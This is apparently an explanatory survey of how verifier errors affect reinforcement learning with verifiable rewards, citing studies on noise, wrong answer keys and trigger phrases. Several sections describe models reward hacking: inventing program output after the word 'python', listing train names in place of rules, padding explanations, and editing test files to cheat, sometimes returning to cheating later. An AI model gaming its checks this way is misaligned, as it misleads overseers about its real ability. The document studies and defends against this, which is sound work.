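A verifier's error is random if it is equally likely on every right answer, or on every wrong one. It is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A solver cannot learn to cause random errors, but it may learn to write answers with a property that the verifier rewards by mistake.

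### Random errors and the factor J

Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}$$

If a share c of the solver's attempts at a problem are correct, the average reward is FP + cJ, where FP is the verifier's false positive rate and J is Youden's index. The group-relative update subtracts this average from each reward, so correct attempts end up (1 − c)J above zero on average and wrong attempts cJ below it. With a perfect verifier, these distances would be 1 − c and c, so random errors shrink both to J times their size.

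In the toy puzzle from the first section, a quarter of the attempts are right. If FP is 0.1 and FN is 0.2, J is 0.7 and the average reward is 0.275. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.447, compared with 0.433 for a perfect verifier. After dividing by it, right attempts have an average advantage of 1.18 instead of 1.73, and wrong ones have −0.39 instead of −0.58. Some individual verdicts are wrong, but over many attempts the solver moves in the right direction at about two-thirds of the speed it would with a perfect verifier.

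Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this result to predict the course of training. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, s the standard deviation of the rewards and η the size of the training steps, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and verifier errors affect only the speed. Training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the solver drifts. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones and the solver gets worse.

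Dividing by the standard deviation gives the two kinds of error unequal effects. On a problem that the solver gets right 1% of the time, the advantages of right and wrong attempts differ by about 10 with a perfect verifier. Rejecting a fifth of the right answers lowers the difference to 9.0, while accepting a fifth of the wrong ones lowers it to 2.0, although J is 0.8 in both cases. False negatives do more damage late in training. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

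### How well the prediction holds

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with correct verdicts finished at 20.8%, while runs with a J of 0.3 finished at 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. These runs were short, so the noisy ones may not have had time to catch up.

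Other experiments suggest that some models tolerate a lot of noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP and reversed the verdicts for randomly chosen groups of attempts. The average score stayed within one point of normal training with up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without noise.

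The effect of noise also depends on how the errors are distributed, however. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing all the verdicts on a problem together did. This is probably because, when all eight attempts at a problem are right, reversing every verdict still gives them equal rewards and the solver learns nothing from them, whereas reversing a single verdict gives one right attempt an advantage of −2.65, which trains the solver away from a correct answer.

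The choice of model matters too. Lv and colleagues' Llama model collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, although J was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. In Rad and colleagues' own equations, accuracy under such a penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training would not necessarily recover the losses.

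A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − FP)/J. In the example above, an accepted answer then earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction has to come after subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation, because those steps would otherwise cancel it. When J is small, the correction magnifies chance variation.

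In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this correction and another that requires only the false-negative rate. They estimated that rate during training by having a small language model reconsider about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the second correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats, but raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with ordinary verifiers.

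### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time, so its errors do not average out. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier work underestimated the damage. They found right answers in the supposedly all-wrong data that some researchers claimed to have trained on successfully. Gupta and Joshi cite one set of a model's "wrong" answers in which 16.4% were correct.

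After Zhu and Kang removed these, models trained on wrong answer keys did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Real annotation mistakes in database questions lowered accuracy by 5–12%. The correction for false negatives did not help, even with the true error rates, and the only method that worked was rechecking the answer keys.

The loss is still smaller than expected from J. A key that is always wrong rejects every right answer, so FN is 1 and J is at most zero. Training on such keys should therefore achieve nothing or do harm, yet the models stayed within about 10% of those trained on correct keys. Some of the gain from RLVR apparently doesn't depend on accurate verdicts.

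### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards that had nothing to do with its answers, so J was zero. As Gupta and Joshi recount, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

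Researchers disagree about why faulty rewards can improve a Qwen model's scores. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model. They argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, including a useful one of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another group thinks the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards brought stable gains. A third group calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains. It also reports gains in some non-Qwen models, which it attributes to how strong those models already were before this training.

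The dispute affects the evidence on noisy verifiers, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. If a model improves with random rewards, its improvement with a noisy verifier doesn't show that the verifier was good enough. A comparison with random rewards, on problems newer than the model, would help show whether the verifier contributed to the improvement.

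### Errors that a solver can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program computed the right answers, so the researchers could compare the solver's reward with its real accuracy. The table gives pass@1 on new problems after 500 training steps.

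| The verifier's planted error | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
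| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, though the OLMo model lost 13.5 points from random false negatives, which was more than a short delay. Systematic false negatives did little harm because the solvers learned to avoid the rejected format. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so J was close to zero at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

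The two trigger words had different effects because the solver behaved differently when it used each one. It added "Certainly" and still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly, but once the verifier accepted every attempt, all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "python", the solver wrote a short program and then invented its output, since it had no interpreter to run it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated from the true verdicts, of the attempts that contain the trigger. If two of the four attempts in a group are right and two are wrong, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears only in one of the wrong attempts has a conditional advantage of −1 in that group.

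The researchers then trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Attempts containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

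Common phrases that appeared with wrong answers led to collapse. In the second row, the solver ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers tended to die out before spreading. Phrases that appeared with right answers spread even when they were rare, and accuracy levelled off. A trigger has no effect if the solver never produces it. One Qwen model that already followed instructions never wrote "python" during training and learned normally.

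The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these results. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but accuracy was lower than when the verifier accepted both kinds. A one-sided error probably trains the solver to overestimate or underestimate.

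J also fails to predict the result here. The verifier with the "python" trigger accepted every right answer, so FN was zero and J could not be negative. The random-error model therefore predicts no progress at worst, but accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. In that model, all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, whereas this verifier always accepted one kind and rejected the rest.

When the researchers used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, the runs that had levelled off mostly recovered. To prevent collapse with "python", they needed it on every second step. The solver usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the solver learned only from the steps that used the perfect verifier. This remedy is of little use if running a trusted verifier on half of all training steps is impractical.

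### One pass or many

A calculation shows why repeated training is riskier than filtering once. Suppose a solver does the arithmetic in 99% of its attempts and gets 20% of those right. In the other 1%, it uses a shortcut that always gives a wrong answer and always passes. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 198 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so filtering once produces a data set that is 95% correct.

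Suppose the solver learns from this data to use the shortcut in 4.8% of its attempts at new problems, while its arithmetic stays the same. Shortcuts then make up 20% of the accepted answers in the second round, 56% in the third and 86% in the fourth. The odds of a shortcut grow fivefold each round because attempts that use it pass five times as often as attempts that do the arithmetic.

If the solver's arithmetic improves in the meantime, the shortcut spreads more slowly. At 50% accuracy the shortcut's odds only double, and at 100% they stop growing. This may explain why the "python" trigger had almost no effect when the checker rewarded it only half of the time. The trigger was rewarded more often than arithmetic at first, but it was rare, and arithmetic overtook it once the solver could get more than half of the problems right. The same explanation fits the 80% case, where the Qwen model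 began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the weak effect at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure does not depend on how often the checker rewards the trigger.

Repeated rejection fine-tuning on fresh attempts carries the same risk. RLVR usually involves many more rounds and also discourages honest attempts that fail. However, the shortcut in this calculation works on every problem. Learning a shortcut that works on only one problem does not help the solver pass any others, so such a shortcut cannot spread in this way.

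### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang's MBPP experiment tested natural errors of this narrower kind, since the original tests accept the same wrong programs every time. He trained one group of models with those tests and another with the additional ones from EvalPlus. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, and each group had five runs of 400 steps. He preregistered the main analysis.

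Adding tests made the training reward a more accurate measure of progress but hardly improved the models. The original tests had inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with the additional tests were only 0.20 points better on new tasks, and the upper bound of that estimate was 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results.

Errors did not become more common even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the problems. In the largest category, all 55 were different, so the solver was not repeating one trick. This supports the view that a shortcut has to work on many problems before it can spread. But no one has run an experiment that changes only the number of problems a shortcut works on, and Egashira and colleagues' tasks and models also differed from Zhang's. Stronger models might find a shortcut that Zhang's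 could not.

Developers can repair a checker's worst gaps with little effort. They can find these gaps by auditing the untrained model's programs, as Zhang did. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Solvers also exploit verifiers that have no planted trigger. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train. Some models listed the trains that go east, which passes the check but explains nothing. Others disguised the list as a rule by naming particular cars.

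The remedy was to rename the trains and cars and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list of names fails. This check found 184 lists among GPT-5 Nano's answers to the 250 hardest tasks. The model had found a real rule for only 3% of those tasks, but the original verifier would have accepted its answers to about 77%.

Lists were more common on harder tasks. They also became more common as GPT-5 Mini was given more computation for reasoning, rising from none in 1,000 tasks at the lowest setting to more than 80 at the highest. The larger GPT-5 produced only four. Models that, as far as the researchers could tell, had no RLVR training produced no lists. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced none, but a later version of one of them, with more RLVR training, produced some.

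Helff and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original verifier and one with the stricter verifier. With the original, the training reward and the stricter verifier's score diverged after about 250 steps and were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10 by step 500. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

Renaming works only for tasks in which names should not matter. For code, hidden tests play a similar role, as in the induction tasks of *Absolute Zero*. But hidden tests can also have gaps, and a solver may still find those gaps if the tests are part of its reward.

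### When the solver can change the test

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the solver has to reach a target number by combining a set of numbers with arithmetic, using each number once. It can edit two files, one containing its answer and the other containing the test. A separate program checks whether the answer is right. An attempt counts as cheating if it passes the test with a wrong answer.

Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stopped improving. In another experiment, six models first learned to imitate recorded attempts, of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. A small flaw in filtered data can therefore become serious once reinforcement learning begins. When the researchers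 filtered the recorded attempts with the true check, this inherited cheating disappeared.

A model may also return to cheating after it seems to have stopped. In a similar setting, Wu and Tang (2026) found that the solver tried and failed to change the test, went back to honest work, and later succeeded in cheating. The later cheating emerged most readily when honest attempts seldom earned a reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually cheated 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the problems. When the researchers reduced the advantage of attempts whose internal activity resembled a known pattern for shortcuts, cheating fell to 24.9% and accuracy rose to 12.0%. This partial remedy requires access to the model's internal activity, and the researchers tested it on only one kind of cheating.

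Keeping the test out of the solver's reach is more reliable. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues do this in their software loop by restoring the test files before checking a repair. Gupta and Joshi also cite a benchmark of models that use software tools, in which stricter protection of the grading programs cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing task success. The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether a solver in training would have found another way to reach the grading programs.

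Zhang cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can go on to misbehave in much broader ways. He points out that the wrong programs in his own experiment were not attempts to cheat. Such attempts seem to produce the broader effect, but he did not test this. He also describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training with a true reward reduced cheating to 3%, but the model kept the ability to cheat, so a low rate of cheating does not show that training has removed that ability.

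### Testing the verifier before training

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing verifiers to find their weaknesses before the solver does. Fuzzing is a standard way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. The targets include verifiers that run only the tests the solver can see and verifiers that treat a program's printed output as proof that it works. Fuzzing can expose such defects without training, but only those its inputs happen to reach.

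Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried to predict what each kind of weakness would do. They used programs that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool in question. The solver had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which ones matter. The true score combines precision, the share of named features that matter, and recall, the share of the necessary features that the solver named:

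$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose three features determine a decision and the solver names eight, including those three. Recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the score is 0.55. A weaker verifier that checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision would give this answer full marks, so the solver could name nearly every feature without lowering its score.

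The researchers measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two answers, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained 4-billion-parameter models with each verifier for 150 steps. The true score was 0.731 before this training.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
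| The exact score, with some related features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844 |
| Naming the necessary features, with no penalty for others | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Naming enough features to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The solvers learned to pad their explanations under both verifiers that ignored unnecessary features. In the fourth row, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 while the true score fell. The verifier in the last row had the highest selection error but did less damage. Almost every answer contained the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the rewards were equal and the solver had nothing to learn from.

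Selection error alone therefore cannot predict the result. Arunkumar and colleagues also considered whether the verifier tends to score answers too high or too low, and ran a short trial to see how often its rewards were all equal. Together these measures predicted the type of failure. Training with the verifier in the fourth row did harm in all ten repeat runs, and clear harm in seven. The amount of harm varied, and the researchers could not explain why. Their audit also requires an exact score, which most tasks lack.

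### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot, in general, detect false positives by watching the training closely. Suppose a verifier accepts two different answers to a problem, A and B. Both may be right, or only A, or only B. The verifier gives the same verdicts in all three cases, so the solver receives the same rewards and changes in the same way, and any record of the answers, verdicts and internal weights will look the same.

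A monitor that uses only this record therefore raises an alarm equally often whether or not there are errors. Even a developer who knows that one of the answers is wrong cannot tell from the record which one it is. Training that makes B less likely removes an error if A is right, but it removes the right answer if B is right.

A rising reward doesn't show that the solver is improving either. Suppose the share of attempts that the checker accepts rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted attempts that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The solver's real accuracy has fallen from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues show that this process can reinforce itself, because wrong answers influence training in proportion to their share of accepted answers.

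The proof assumes that developers have only the verifier for judging which accepted answers are right, but they often know more. For example, anyone who reads a list of train names can see that it isn't a rule, and Helff and colleagues could turn that knowledge into a second check.

Moya and colleagues suggest auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to adjust each training step. They prove that this can make accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely, provided the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward. The guarantee applies only to the solver at that step, so audits have to continue as the solver changes. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the answers was enough to reduce errors and raise accuracy.

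A developer can detect a problem by auditing a small number of accepted answers. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If only 0.5% are wrong, the developer needs a sample of about 600 for the same chance. In the shortcut calculation, an even smaller share of wrong answers could grow into a majority within a few more rounds.
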